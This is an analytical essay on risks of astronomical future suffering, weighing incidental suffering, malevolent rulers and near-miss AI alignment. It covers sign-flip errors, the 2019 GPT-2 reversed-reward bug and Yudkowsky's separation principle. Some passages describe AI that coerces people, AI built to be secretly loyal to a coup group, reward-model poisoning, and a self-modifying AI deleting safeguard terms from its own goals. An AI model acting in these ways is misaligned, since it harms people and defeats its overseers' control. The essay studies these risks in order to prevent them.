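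Tomasik gives a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving happiness aside. This is a personal estimate, last updated in 2019, and it doesn't separate incidental suffering from other kinds. He doesn't expect an AI that replaced humans to solve the problem, since even a paperclip-making AI would need workers that might be sentient. He thinks some indifferent AI systems might cause much more suffering than one with humane values, and others might cause less.

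### AI that inherits human neglect

People who care about suffering in principle can still cause it incidentally, and an AI that learned its values from them could do the same. This is a central concern of *The moral blind spot in AI governance* (July 2026), by Jon Leighton and David Veldran. They argue that a technically successful alignment of AI with present values and practices could amplify humanity's moral errors and make them permanent. They say others have overlooked the entire category of uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values.

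The table below takes examples from their list of scenarios and sorts them by whether the suffering is a by-product or deliberate.

| Their category | Suffering as a by-product | Suffering inflicted deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Human misuse of AI | More intensive factory farming; AI systems that suffer while serving other objectives | Repression and punishment by governments |
| Uncontrolled, misaligned AI | Exploitation of humans as resources; side effects of pursuing other goals | Suffering used to secure compliance or deter opposition; retaliation |
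| Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values | Expansion of factory farming and wild animal suffering; copies of lives that contain severe, chronic suffering | Digital suffering as a strategy in conflict |

Most scenarios in the third category involve suffering as a by-product. The full list also includes unemployment, addictive products and other harms far below cosmic scale, and it gives no probabilities for any scenario. The list supports the view that incidental suffering has many possible sources, but it can't show how much suffering to expect from them.

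Some evidence suggests that the neglect already extends to AI policy. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Stewart reports that governance frameworks systematically leave out animals' interests. When the frameworks mention animals, they usually treat them as resources for humans or parts of an ecosystem. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours published a guest essay whose author worries more about terrible moral errors in a rich, technologically advanced world than about extinction, partly because nearly every past society has committed some great evil.

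*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that AI ethics gives too much attention to speculative artificial minds and too little to the documented harm that algorithms do to people. This is a serious objection to working on digital suffering at all, but it is no reason to rank conflict or malevolence above incidental suffering, since those two pathways are at least as speculative.

### Does efficiency favour suffering?

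In 2017 Ben West argued that people are "not evil, just lazy", and that technological progress should therefore reduce suffering. People farm animals because it is the easiest way to get meat. Once they can grow meat from cells more cheaply, the easiest option will also cause less suffering. Machines have already replaced many working horses and much forced labour.

Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, replies that the reduction in suffering in West's examples was a coincidence. Tractors replaced horses because horses are weak and tire easily. If horses had felt nothing, tractors would still have been better. The history therefore shows that progress removes the physical limits of biological bodies, which digital minds wouldn't share. It gives no general reason to expect progress to remove suffering.

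West answered with the example of quicksort, a fast method of sorting a list. He was fairly confident that quicksort involves no suffering and that a sorting program that did suffer would be slower. He didn't know whether this holds for more complex tasks, but said he would be surprised if Buhler were more than 90% confident that it doesn't. Buhler conceded that suffering may well be an inefficient way to motivate an algorithm, but thought the argument failed for other uses, such as experiments that depend on the subject being sentient. By then, West had become more worried that suffering might be useful to some future systems.

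The exchange does more to weaken the case for expecting suffering among digital workers than the case for expecting it in simulations. The two sides also need to prove different things, because West said that most computation would have to involve suffering for the future to be bad overall, while an s-risk can involve a far smaller share.

Whether a suffering-free design would be cheap enough can be put in simple terms. Let c be the extra cost of a design that avoids suffering, and let w be the most an agent would pay to avoid it. The agent causes the suffering if

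c > w.

Most people have a small but positive w. Some pay more for meat or eggs from animals that farmers treated better, and hardly anyone pays extra for cruelty. Cheaper alternatives would therefore help in a world that people control, and Buhler tentatively accepts West's separate argument that technology will lower the cost of avoiding suffering. For a completely indifferent AI, w is zero, so it will use the painful design if the painless one takes even slightly more resources, however many minds it creates. If the painless design takes slightly fewer resources, the AI will use that one, and no suffering will result from this source.

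Tomasik's dialogue describes two such designs. With "gradients of bliss", an AI's research programs always feel good, and feel even better when they make a discovery. With "gradients of agony", they always feel bad, and a discovery brings temporary relief. Pearce (2026), in *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes*, proposes replacing pain with gradients of bliss throughout the living world. If both designs work equally well, even a slight concern for suffering would be enough to favour gradients of bliss. DiGiovanni accepts that digital labour would be unlikely to create an s-risk by default if painless designs were very easy, but thinks it is unclear whether they will be.

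An AI with some concern for suffering could also cause a great deal of it if it would lose a lot by waiting. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that wants to maximise happiness minus suffering. Bostrom once estimated that every second's delay in colonising space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. If the superintelligence took this figure literally, it might build its spacecraft with suffering subroutines rather than wait for a painless design.

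### Minds built for happiness, and wider moral concern

People may instead design digital minds to be happy. Carl Shulman argues that if pleasure and suffering take equal amounts of energy to produce, even a weak preference for pleasure could lead an advanced civilisation to create more pleasure than suffering. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes a future with more suffering than happiness less likely. But happiness elsewhere doesn't cancel an s-risk, and technology that can produce extreme pleasure might also produce extreme pain.

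Employers might also keep digital workers happy if contented workers were more productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects that digital copies of human brains would spend most of their time working but be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on economic pressure happening to favour well-being. Anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive, and competition would then favour employers who used them.

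Moral concern may widen to include digital minds, as it has widened to include more kinds of people and animals. Survey results are mixed. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin cite a 2021 study in which only about a third of a representative sample of US adults accepted or leaned towards the view that the law should protect sentient AI systems as persons. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, 71.1% of respondents thought people should treat sentient AI systems with respect, and 57.4% supported welfare standards to protect them. Respondents gave up nothing by giving these answers, and people also express concern for farm animals while continuing to buy cheap meat.

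Wider concern could even backfire. DiGiovanni suggests that a civilisation that valued digital or animal lives might create many more of them, some of which might be miserable. Concern for these minds also protects them only if those who hold it keep enough influence over the future. If an AI had taken control, a change in human opinion would not make it treat these minds better.

### Expert forecasts about digital minds

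The largest uncertainty in most of these mechanisms is whether digital minds will exist. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people about this in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who reported no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, but counted only those whose capacity for welfare (faring well or badly) is at least roughly that of a typical human.

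The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle. The group put the probability that someone will eventually create one at 73%, with median estimates of 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Assuming that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median participant forecast that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

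The researchers asked whether the welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative overall ten years after the first one appeared. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive), the 52 respondents gave a median answer of 5 and a mean of 4.4. A fifth expected a negative balance. The optimists expected developers to design for well-being, or digital minds to modify themselves to avoid bad experiences. The pessimists cited painful training, monotonous work and a lack of legal protection.

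Participants' median estimate was that people would create 37% of digital minds on purpose, but one large group expected the share to be very small and another expected it to be most or all. The share matters for incidental suffering because a company that doesn't know it has made a sentient mind has no reason to design it for happiness. Participants also generally expected the public to underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare.

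Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important. But a larger and more representative 2025 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues produced a similar date. In that survey, the median AI researcher and the median member of the US public both gave a 50% probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2050.

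The forecasts about welfare are less useful for ranking the pathways. Even if the overall balance of welfare were positive, 1% of a billion human-sized minds, or ten million, could be in agony. That would still be far less suffering than an s-risk in Baumann's sense, and the survey's ten-year period probably ends long before any civilisation could spread through space.

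## The case for putting malevolent people first

Even if developers found a cheap way to build digital minds that never suffer by accident, whoever controlled them could still choose to hurt them. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make the main case for worrying about malevolent people. They argue that certain harmful traits tend to occur together and that people with these traits often gain power. Such people led some of the most destructive regimes in history, and advanced technology could let a future ruler like them do more harm for much longer.

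### The dark tetrad

Psychologists call Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism the dark tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others to get what they want. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Sadists take pleasure in other people's pain. Everyone falls somewhere on a scale for each trait, and slight tendencies are common. Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for people who have at least some of the traits to a very high degree.

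People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. In 2018 Moshagen and colleagues proposed that a general "Dark Factor" underlies them all, much as general intelligence underlies different mental abilities. This is the best-supported step of the argument. But *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on how to measure the traits, points out that their definitions overlap. Some of the correlation may therefore come from similar questions in the questionnaires.

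High levels of malevolent traits are not especially rare. The same essay cites a meta-analysis of 11,497 adults in Western countries that estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5% (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). The estimate falls to 1.2% with a checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. In a separate dataset of more than 37,000 people, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. However, agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences, and some respondents may have been thinking of a particular person who had tormented them.

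### Do such people gain power?

In the same meta-analysis, the prevalence of psychopathy was 12.9% in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point measure of the Dark Factor. A 2019 study linked all four traits to a desire for power.

The traits can also ruin a career. Psychopathy is associated with prison and homelessness, probably because many psychopaths are impulsive. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are callous but patient, and researchers know little about such people because most studies of psychopaths have looked at prisoners.

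The evidence moderately supports this step. Students do not represent the general public well, and being a middle manager is very different from running a country. A study that followed 1,526 people over time found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work.

### The dictators

Althaus and Baumann's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler ordered a film of the executions of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler watched it repeatedly. One biography reports that Mao enjoyed watching torture.

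Three men are too few to generalize from, and historians may look harder for cruelty in rulers who did terrible damage. In a proper test, raters would assess the personalities of many rulers without knowing how their rule turned out. Althaus and Baumann would welcome a more rigorous analysis but expect it to be difficult. They also accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. They still think personality matters, partly because Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm.

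Althaus has since given ideology more attention. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, he and his co-authors define a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. They classified the largest mass killings since 1800 and attributed 174 million deaths, or 69% of the total, to fanatical actors. They also consider fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities in that period.

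These figures cover only intentional killing, so they leave out about 30 million deaths in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which the essay blames on delusional farming policies. They also leave out farm animals. They therefore can't show that cruelty has caused more suffering than indifference or incompetence. Althaus and his co-authors accept that natural and accidental harms still dominate today. They expect this to change because a very advanced civilisation would have so much control that outcomes would mostly depend on what powerful agents wanted. That is a good reason to expect less disease and famine, which nearly everyone wants to end, but a weaker reason to expect less incidental suffering, because an indifferent agent wouldn't use its control to prevent it.

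### Rule without an end

Past dictators needed soldiers and officials who might turn on them, had foreign enemies, and grew old. Internal revolt has been the weakest of these limits on their power, at least for the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, while foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. The North Korean regime has lasted since 1948.

Advanced AI could weaken all of these limits. It could watch the population and do the work of people who might otherwise refuse orders. Life extension or whole brain emulation, which would copy a brain onto a computer, might keep a ruler alive indefinitely. Foreign powers might be unable to intervene if future weapons favour defence, much as nuclear weapons help protect North Korea today. The ruler wouldn't need to control everything, either. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*,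 fanatics who held only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering.

A small group might also use AI to seize power. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems, or build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Althaus and his co-authors think this danger may be greatest in the United States, where a few companies have the most advanced AI. They suspect that fanatics and malevolent people are only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but differ more in what they would do afterwards.

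No historical evidence bears directly on this step. It assumes technologies that don't yet exist and that powerful AI will obey the person who controls it. If developers can't make AI do what anyone wants, a dictator can't use it to carry out his wishes either.

### Sadism, hatred and retribution

A ruler could have several reasons for wanting others to suffer, and these might lead to very different amounts of suffering. A sadist, for example, enjoys other people's pain. Experiments suggest that sadistic people care whether the victim is really suffering, so a digital character that only looked hurt might not satisfy them. But one person can observe only a limited amount of suffering, and nobody knows whether a powerful sadist would create suffering he could never observe.

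Hatred has led to some of the worst crimes in history, but someone who hates another group may be content to see it driven out or destroyed. An s-risk would usually require the perpetrator to keep victims alive or keep creating new ones.

Retribution rests on the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. A person can hold this belief on principle, without anger or enjoyment. It can justify punishment that no one else witnesses and that never ends. *David Althaus's Shortform* suggests that the retribution fanatical ideologies demand may be even more worrying than sadism. Retribution often combines with hatred, since people who hate a group may come to see everyone in it as a wrongdoer.

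Retribution may also be the most common of the three. Psychological research suggests that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive, whereas strong sadism is unusual. Even the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for his compassionate view of human behaviour, opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of making Hitler suffer terribly. Most people would punish only a few serious offenders and wouldn't want the punishment to last forever, but a fanatical ideology can remove both limits.

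Althaus and his co-authors tried to find out how many people already reject those limits. They surveyed adults in six countries and counted those who met three conditions. Respondents had to agree that, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

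The survey is weak evidence of what anyone would actually do. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents met the criteria for inclusion, and the online samples did not represent the countries' populations. The questions were also very strange, and many people answered them inconsistently. Even so, the results suggest that this attitude is not confined to sadists, since support for creating hell correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25).

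### Tests of character

The remedy Althaus and Baumann discuss most is a test for malevolence that people can't cheat. Psychologists mostly use interviews and questionnaires, and an intelligent person can lie in both. Former colleagues could rate a candidate instead, but the candidate might have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day detect pleasure at the sight of other people's pain, but researchers would probably have to develop such a test on diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from people clever enough to avoid a diagnosis.

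Assessors could also study what people say. *Mapping Threats from Terrorists and Tyrants* (Ebner and Whitehouse, 2026) presents a framework for detecting psychological and social risk factors for mass violence from language. An assessor could apply such a method to speeches without the speaker's consent. However, a careful politician also chooses his words in public, so his speeches may not reveal these risk factors.

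Even a fairly accurate test for malevolence would wrongly flag many people, because most candidates aren't malevolent. Suppose a test correctly flags 90% of malevolent people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If 30 candidates out of 1,000 are malevolent, the test will flag 27 of them along with 97 of the other 970, so more than three-quarters of the people it flags won't be malevolent. An employer with plenty of good applicants might accept that error rate, but it would be hard to justify barring candidates from an election on this basis.

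Althaus and Baumann compare screening for malevolent traits to the checks for a top-secret security clearance, which people accept because the stakes are high. They would screen heads of government, people whose feedback trains very powerful AI, and the first people to have their brains copied onto a computer. They warn that a government could misuse the tests by branding its opponents as psychopaths. Some voters may also like ruthless leaders.

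Many fanatics also don't have unusually dark personalities. Even a perfect test for the dark tetrad could fail to flag a sincere, self-sacrificing leader who believes that millions of people deserve endless pain. If retribution really is the most common motive, this is a serious gap.

The most controversial proposal is to select against extreme dark traits if people come to use genetic enhancement, especially when they are trying to produce very intelligent children. Althaus and Baumann don't advocate enhancement itself, and they consider it premature to campaign publicly for this kind of selection. Selecting on personality would probably be difficult, and a totalitarian government could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness.

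### Control over powerful AI

In the later work on fanaticism, Althaus and his co-authors put more emphasis on who controls AI. They favour better security against the theft of AI models, limits on access to advanced chips, and AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. These measures work against both sadists and fanatics, and they don't require anyone to judge a person's character.

These measures have their own weaknesses. Restrictions on chip exports can increase tension between countries and encourage the excluded country to develop its own chips. Security against outside thieves does little to stop a company's own leaders from misusing its AI. The people who write a rule against helping with coups might leave themselves an exception. For that reason, the essay also recommends audits for secret loyalties and wider access to powerful systems.

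Many people already work on AI security and defending democracy, so one more person may add little there. Work on malevolence itself is much more neglected. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* lists the problem as "sometimes recommended" because the charity knows of fewer promising opportunities than in its top priority areas. The charity considers the size of the problem unclear.

### How many rulers want suffering for its own sake?

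Most of the cruelty in history served some other aim. King Leopold II's forces in the Congo cut off workers' hands, but the regime mainly wanted money. Dictators' purges also had a practical use, since a ruler who removes ambitious officers is harder to overthrow, though this can't explain violence against ordinary people. Althaus and Baumann themselves write that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate.

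A critic made a similar objection in an online discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, arguing that the Mongols built an empire without needing to think their enemies evil, and that European colonists conquered other peoples because they had better weapons. In the critic's view, imbalances of power cause atrocities, and ideology mostly just accompanies them. The best protection would then be to spread power widely, whatever the character of the people who hold it.

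One argument for putting malevolent people first is that a ruler who only wants power has no reason to make anyone suffer forever. If he tortures people to crush a revolt, he can stop when the revolt is over. A ruler who wants the suffering itself has no such reason to stop, and could continue indefinitely if he didn't fear removal. Suppose that 99 of 100 equally brutal rulers each use torture for ten years to secure their power, for a total of 990 years. If the last ruler tortures people for a million years because he wants them to suffer, he alone is responsible for about 99.9% of all the years of torture.

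This is the strongest argument for putting malevolence first, but it assumes that the ruler's wish to cause suffering lasts and that he acts on it at a large scale. Many people with dark traits seem to wish they didn't have them, and a ruler with advanced technology might be able to change himself. Malevolent people also tend to be self-centred, so a sadist might be satisfied with a palace full of victims, which would be horrific but too small in scale to be an s-risk.

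Fanatics seem more likely to approve of their own desires and to have ambitions on a cosmic scale. But they could run out of people to punish. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that followers might keep proving their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and finding new enemies, as happened in Mao's Cultural Revolution. They admit it is far-fetched that this would go on for ever.

It is also unclear how likely such a ruler is to gain lasting power. Althaus and his co-authors counted only three authoritarian states that were clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together these produced about 0.5% of the world's economic output. Such states are unlikely to lead in AI, so the greater danger may come from the theft of a leading country's AI, or from a coup or change of leadership there.

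The essay nonetheless states that agential s-risks plausibly account for most expected future harm. Agential s-risks include conflict, so this claim supports ranking malevolence above incidental suffering but not above conflict.

### Malevolence as a risk factor

Malevolent people might do much of their harm through the other pathways. Althaus and Baumann expect such leaders to make wars and arms races more likely, and to be more willing to carry out threats. Such leaders would also be more likely to ignore warning signs while developing AI, which could produce a misaligned system that nobody intended. Althaus and Baumann consider the evidence for malevolent leaders' broader effects on politics and war fairly weak, and are only somewhat confident in these effects.

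On this view, malevolence is a risk factor, a condition that makes many s-risks more likely or more severe without being one itself. Its place in a ranking then depends on what the ranking is for. Suppose, using made-up figures, that malevolent rulers would directly inflict 5 units of expected suffering because they wanted it. Conflict accounts for another 40 units, 10 of which would disappear if no malevolent person held power. As a direct cause of suffering, malevolence ranks far behind conflict, by 5 units to 40. But keeping malevolent people out of power would prevent 15 units, and someone deciding what to work on should count all 15.

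Adding those 15 units to the 40 from conflict would count 10 of them twice. Malevolence should still stay on the list of pathways, because no other pathway covers the remaining 5 units.

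## The case for fearing near-miss alignment most

Keeping malevolent people away from AI would not prevent a mistake by well-meaning developers. Suppose they try to build an AI that cares about minds and almost succeed. Their AI would create minds as its main product, whereas an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would create them, if at all, as tools. If the almost-aligned AI were slightly wrong about what is good for minds, it could fill galaxies with minds that suffer.

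Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, explains the difference by what an AI spends its resources on. A paperclip maximiser might spend little on suffering workers and simulations, because they use material that could become paperclips. In Gloor's "miserable creatures" scenario, developers try to specify certain beings and good conditions for them, but a programming mistake or a loophole makes the conditions bad. The AI then tries to create as many of these beings as possible. To use invented figures, if a paperclip maximiser spent 0.1% of its resources on suffering workers and the near-miss AI spent 90% on equally miserable creatures, the near miss would cause 900 times as much suffering.

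Gloor points out that an indifferent AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as protecting a single paperclip, would have much more room for simulations and other side projects than one that always wants more of its product. The contrast with near misses is therefore sharpest for the second kind of AI.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering gives two examples of near misses, SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds. In SignFlip, an AI has a perfect representation of humanity's utility function V, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that people value more. People tell the AI to maximise V, but a cosmic ray hits its memory and changes a plus to a minus, so it maximises −V. An outcome that people rate at −1,000,000 now counts as +1,000,000. The AI would spread through every galaxy it could reach and fill them with intense torment. The result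 would be worse if its designers had described human values more accurately.

Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays. He worries slightly more about human slips, like the minus signs he missed in his college physics homework, but separate teams could each write the utility function and compare results. People do make this kind of mistake. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether a security warning was genuine. Charles Delavan replied that the email was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Attackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

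In MisconfiguredMinds, an AI tries to make happy creatures but gives them brains prone to mental illness. Tomasik expects the density of suffering to be vastly lower here than in SignFlip. A flipped AI would look for whatever arrangement of matter suffers most, while the AI in MisconfiguredMinds has no reason to remove its creatures' better moments. If the density were a thousandth as high, MisconfiguredMinds would have to be a thousand times as likely as SignFlip to account for the same expected suffering. It might be, since it requires only a mistaken idea of happiness, whereas SignFlip requires a reversed sign in an otherwise flawless system.

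SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds also call for different precautions. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. Reversing either goal gives an AI that creates as much suffering as it can. Tomasik jokes that SignFlip may be the only good argument for a third view, on which happiness matters and suffering doesn't, because an AI with that goal reversed would only remove happiness. In MisconfiguredMinds, negative utilitarianism would be the safest of the three, because its followers would never ask for a universe full of happy creatures.

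Wider moral concern could backfire in both cases. If campaigners persuaded people to care about insects, a flipped AI would have a reason to torment insects too. In MisconfiguredMinds, concern for animals might lead the AI to create more minds with the same computing power. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's has about 3 billion, so the computing power for one simulated human might be enough for 28 simulated cows. Someone who gave a cow's suffering half the weight of a human's would then see 14 times as much suffering in a universe of miserable cows as in one of miserable humans. Tomasik uses the neuron count only as a crude illustration, since the computing power needed to simulate a brain may depend on something else.

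### The one-in-a-million argument

A sign flip threatens people who want less of something rare far more than people who want more of it. Someone who wants more paperclips would lose little if an AI minimised them, because the future will probably contain very few compared with the number an AI could make. But if the future will contain only a tiny part of the suffering that is physically possible, concern for suffering can make it only slightly better, while an AI that maximised suffering could make it enormously worse.

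Tomasik supposes that the default future will contain, on average, one millionth of the maximum possible suffering. Call the maximum 1, and let p be the probability of SignFlip. Without any concern for suffering, the expected amount is the default of 10<sup>−6</sup>. Now suppose that people do give the AI this concern, and that it removes all suffering unless the sign flips. The expected amount becomes

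p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

So concern for suffering does more harm than good if p is greater than one in a million. Similarly, sign flips matter more than all other pathways combined if p is greater than the share of possible suffering we should expect from those other pathways.

The threshold moves when the assumptions change. Let d be the default share of possible suffering, e the part of it that concern would remove, and k the share of the maximum that a flipped AI would achieve. If d is small, concern does harm on balance when, roughly,

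p > e × d / k.

If concern removed only a tenth of the default suffering, the threshold probability of a sign flip would fall to one in ten million. If a flipped AI caused only 1% of the maximum suffering, the threshold would rise to one in ten thousand. If war, cruelty and indifference raised the default suffering to a thousandth of the maximum, the threshold would be one in a thousand.

Tomasik chose the figure of one millionth as an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate to replace it. The calculation also attributes all the harm from an AI with reversed values to concern for suffering. Most people already hate torture, so an AI with ordinary human values reversed would be horrific even if nobody had ever campaigned against suffering. One more campaigner would add little to that harm, though perhaps also little to the good that concern for suffering does.

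The weakest assumption is that there will be a complete and correct V to reverse. As a participant in the online discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* put it, everything about the AI would have to be nearly perfect except for one bit. An AI with a poor idea of what people value would also have a poor idea of the opposite. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone builds an AI with a nearly complete V, a 1 in 1,000 chance that its sign then flips, and a 1 in 100 chance that nobody stops it in time. The combined chance is one in a million, so a small change to any of these numbers would reverse the conclusion.

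Participants in the discussion made guesses on both sides of the threshold. One gave a probability of under one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on the reverse of the intended goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed a problem. Another first put the chance of a catastrophe from such a bug at about 1 in 3,000, then lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing the arguments. The first participant also warned against acting on "one in a million" when someone chose that figure only because they were uncomfortable naming a smaller one. Hardly anyone could make a million such statements and be wrong only once.

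These numbers are too uncertain to show that concern for suffering is harmful, and Tomasik doesn't draw that conclusion. He suspects that such concern is quite positive, at least among people who can do further research on these problems. He is less sure that developers should try to write it explicitly into an AI's goals.

### More alignment can mean more risk

Tomasik argues that without any alignment research, the result would be something like a paperclip maximiser. The risk of a near miss would be practically zero, because nobody would have aimed the AI at human values. The risk would also be zero with perfect alignment, and would peak somewhere in between. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, where a government collects no tax at a rate of 0% or 100% and collects the most at some rate in between.

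A toy model gives this shape. Let a stand for progress in alignment, from 0 to 1. Suppose a is also the probability that the AI's goals involve minds at all, and 1 − a the probability that a serious error remains in them. Then

near-miss risk = a × (1 − a).

The risk is 0.09 when a is 0.1, rises to 0.25 when a is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when a is 0.9. This curve is symmetrical, but the real one could peak early or very late. Nobody knows where the peak is or which side of it we are on, so a little more alignment research could raise or lower the risk of a near miss.

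A similar worry led MichaelStJules (2021) to ask forum users why they expected AI safety work to prevent more s-risks than it causes. If an AI with no interest in minds drove humanity extinct, there might be little suffering afterwards, so work that prevents extinction could leave room for something worse. One user compared alignment to darts. The bullseye is a good future, some other parts of the board are terrible, and a dart that misses the board scores zero. Better aim would be dangerous if developers would otherwise miss the board. But the user argued that developers will try to build AI that does roughly what people want whatever safety researchers do. They will therefore probably hit the board anyway, in which case better aim should help. MichaelStJules was not convinced, because better aim might also make an AI more likely to create astronomical numbers of extra minds.

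The reply is right about the starting point, at least for present language models. Developers train them on human writing and on human judgements of their answers, which is very different from training them to make paperclips. So we are somewhere past the left-hand end of the curve, but we can't tell from this whether we have passed the peak.

Gloor returns to the problem in *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks*. He thinks progress in alignment could turn failures that are far from human values into near misses, but he finds it hard to say whether one more alignment researcher makes s-risks more or less likely. Either way, he expects the effect to be smaller than that of work aimed directly at preventing s-risks. In 2016 he suggested working first on the parts of alignment where a failure would be worst, so that later progress would be less likely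 to end in a terrible near miss.

### A reversed reward at OpenAI

Developers at OpenAI have already trained a model on a reversed goal by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the accident as one of the project's lessons.

They were working with GPT-2, an early language model. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), they used a version with 774 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. In one task, paid labellers read an excerpt from a book and chose the most "positive and happy" of four possible continuations. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 then learned to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. To keep the text natural, the training also included a penalty that grew as GPT-2 drifted away from its original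 way of writing:

training signal = reward − β × drift,

where β sets the size of the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Presumably the reversal of the reward applied to the whole training signal, which on its own would have rewarded GPT-2 for drifting into gibberish. The reversal of the penalty then cancelled that part of the error:

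−(reward + β × drift) = −reward − β × drift.

GPT-2 therefore learned to write natural English that the reward model scored as low as possible. The instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only when the run had finished. They suggested that letting any labeller stop the training, as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker stop the production line, could have prevented this.

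This is good evidence that competent developers can reverse a goal by accident, and that a second error can hide the usual symptom. It is weak evidence about catastrophe, because what the researchers called "maximally bad output" was bad only by the standard of one narrow writing task, and GPT-2 had no way to resist correction. Developers have had years to learn from the incident, but reward models are still easy to reverse on purpose. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) showed that training on 1,000 examples from one subject made two reward models prefer harmful advice on many subjects.

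The labellers' instructions also matter for the near-miss argument because they singled out one kind of text as especially bad, which gave the reversed training a clear target.

### Keeping the worst outcomes out of an AI's goals

Two years before OpenAI reported the bug, Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, had proposed a way to avoid giving an AI such a target. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, calls an AI a hyperexistential risk if its outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. His principle is that a design for advanced AI should be far from any design with such an outcome, in the sense that no simple error could turn one into the other. An AI that maximises V breaks this rule, because a single changed sign turns it into an AI that maximises −V. (It may also be open to extortion,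 since V identifies the most effective threat against it.)

One obvious patch is a decoy. Developers could give the AI the utility function

U = V + W,

where W treats some harmless event as the worst thing that could possibly happen. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper bearing a particular string of characters, which nobody would ever write by chance. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, and that would be no worse than ordinary paperclips.

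Yudkowsky explains why the patch would fail. An AI that can redesign itself would consider what could cause this terrible event. It would realise that the only reason anyone has to produce such pieces of paper is that its own utility function ranks them as the worst outcome. The best way to prevent them would therefore be to delete W from its successor's utility function. Removing this decoy would leave V unprotected again.

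The patch could itself be patched by choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W would no longer prevent it. Developers would then have to weight W so that the AI makes only a small effort to prevent the event, without neglecting everything in V, while a flipped AI would still prefer causing the event again and again to torture. Even a well-chosen W would work only if the error reversed the whole of U. If it reversed V alone, the AI would maximise −V + W, and W would not divert it from torture.

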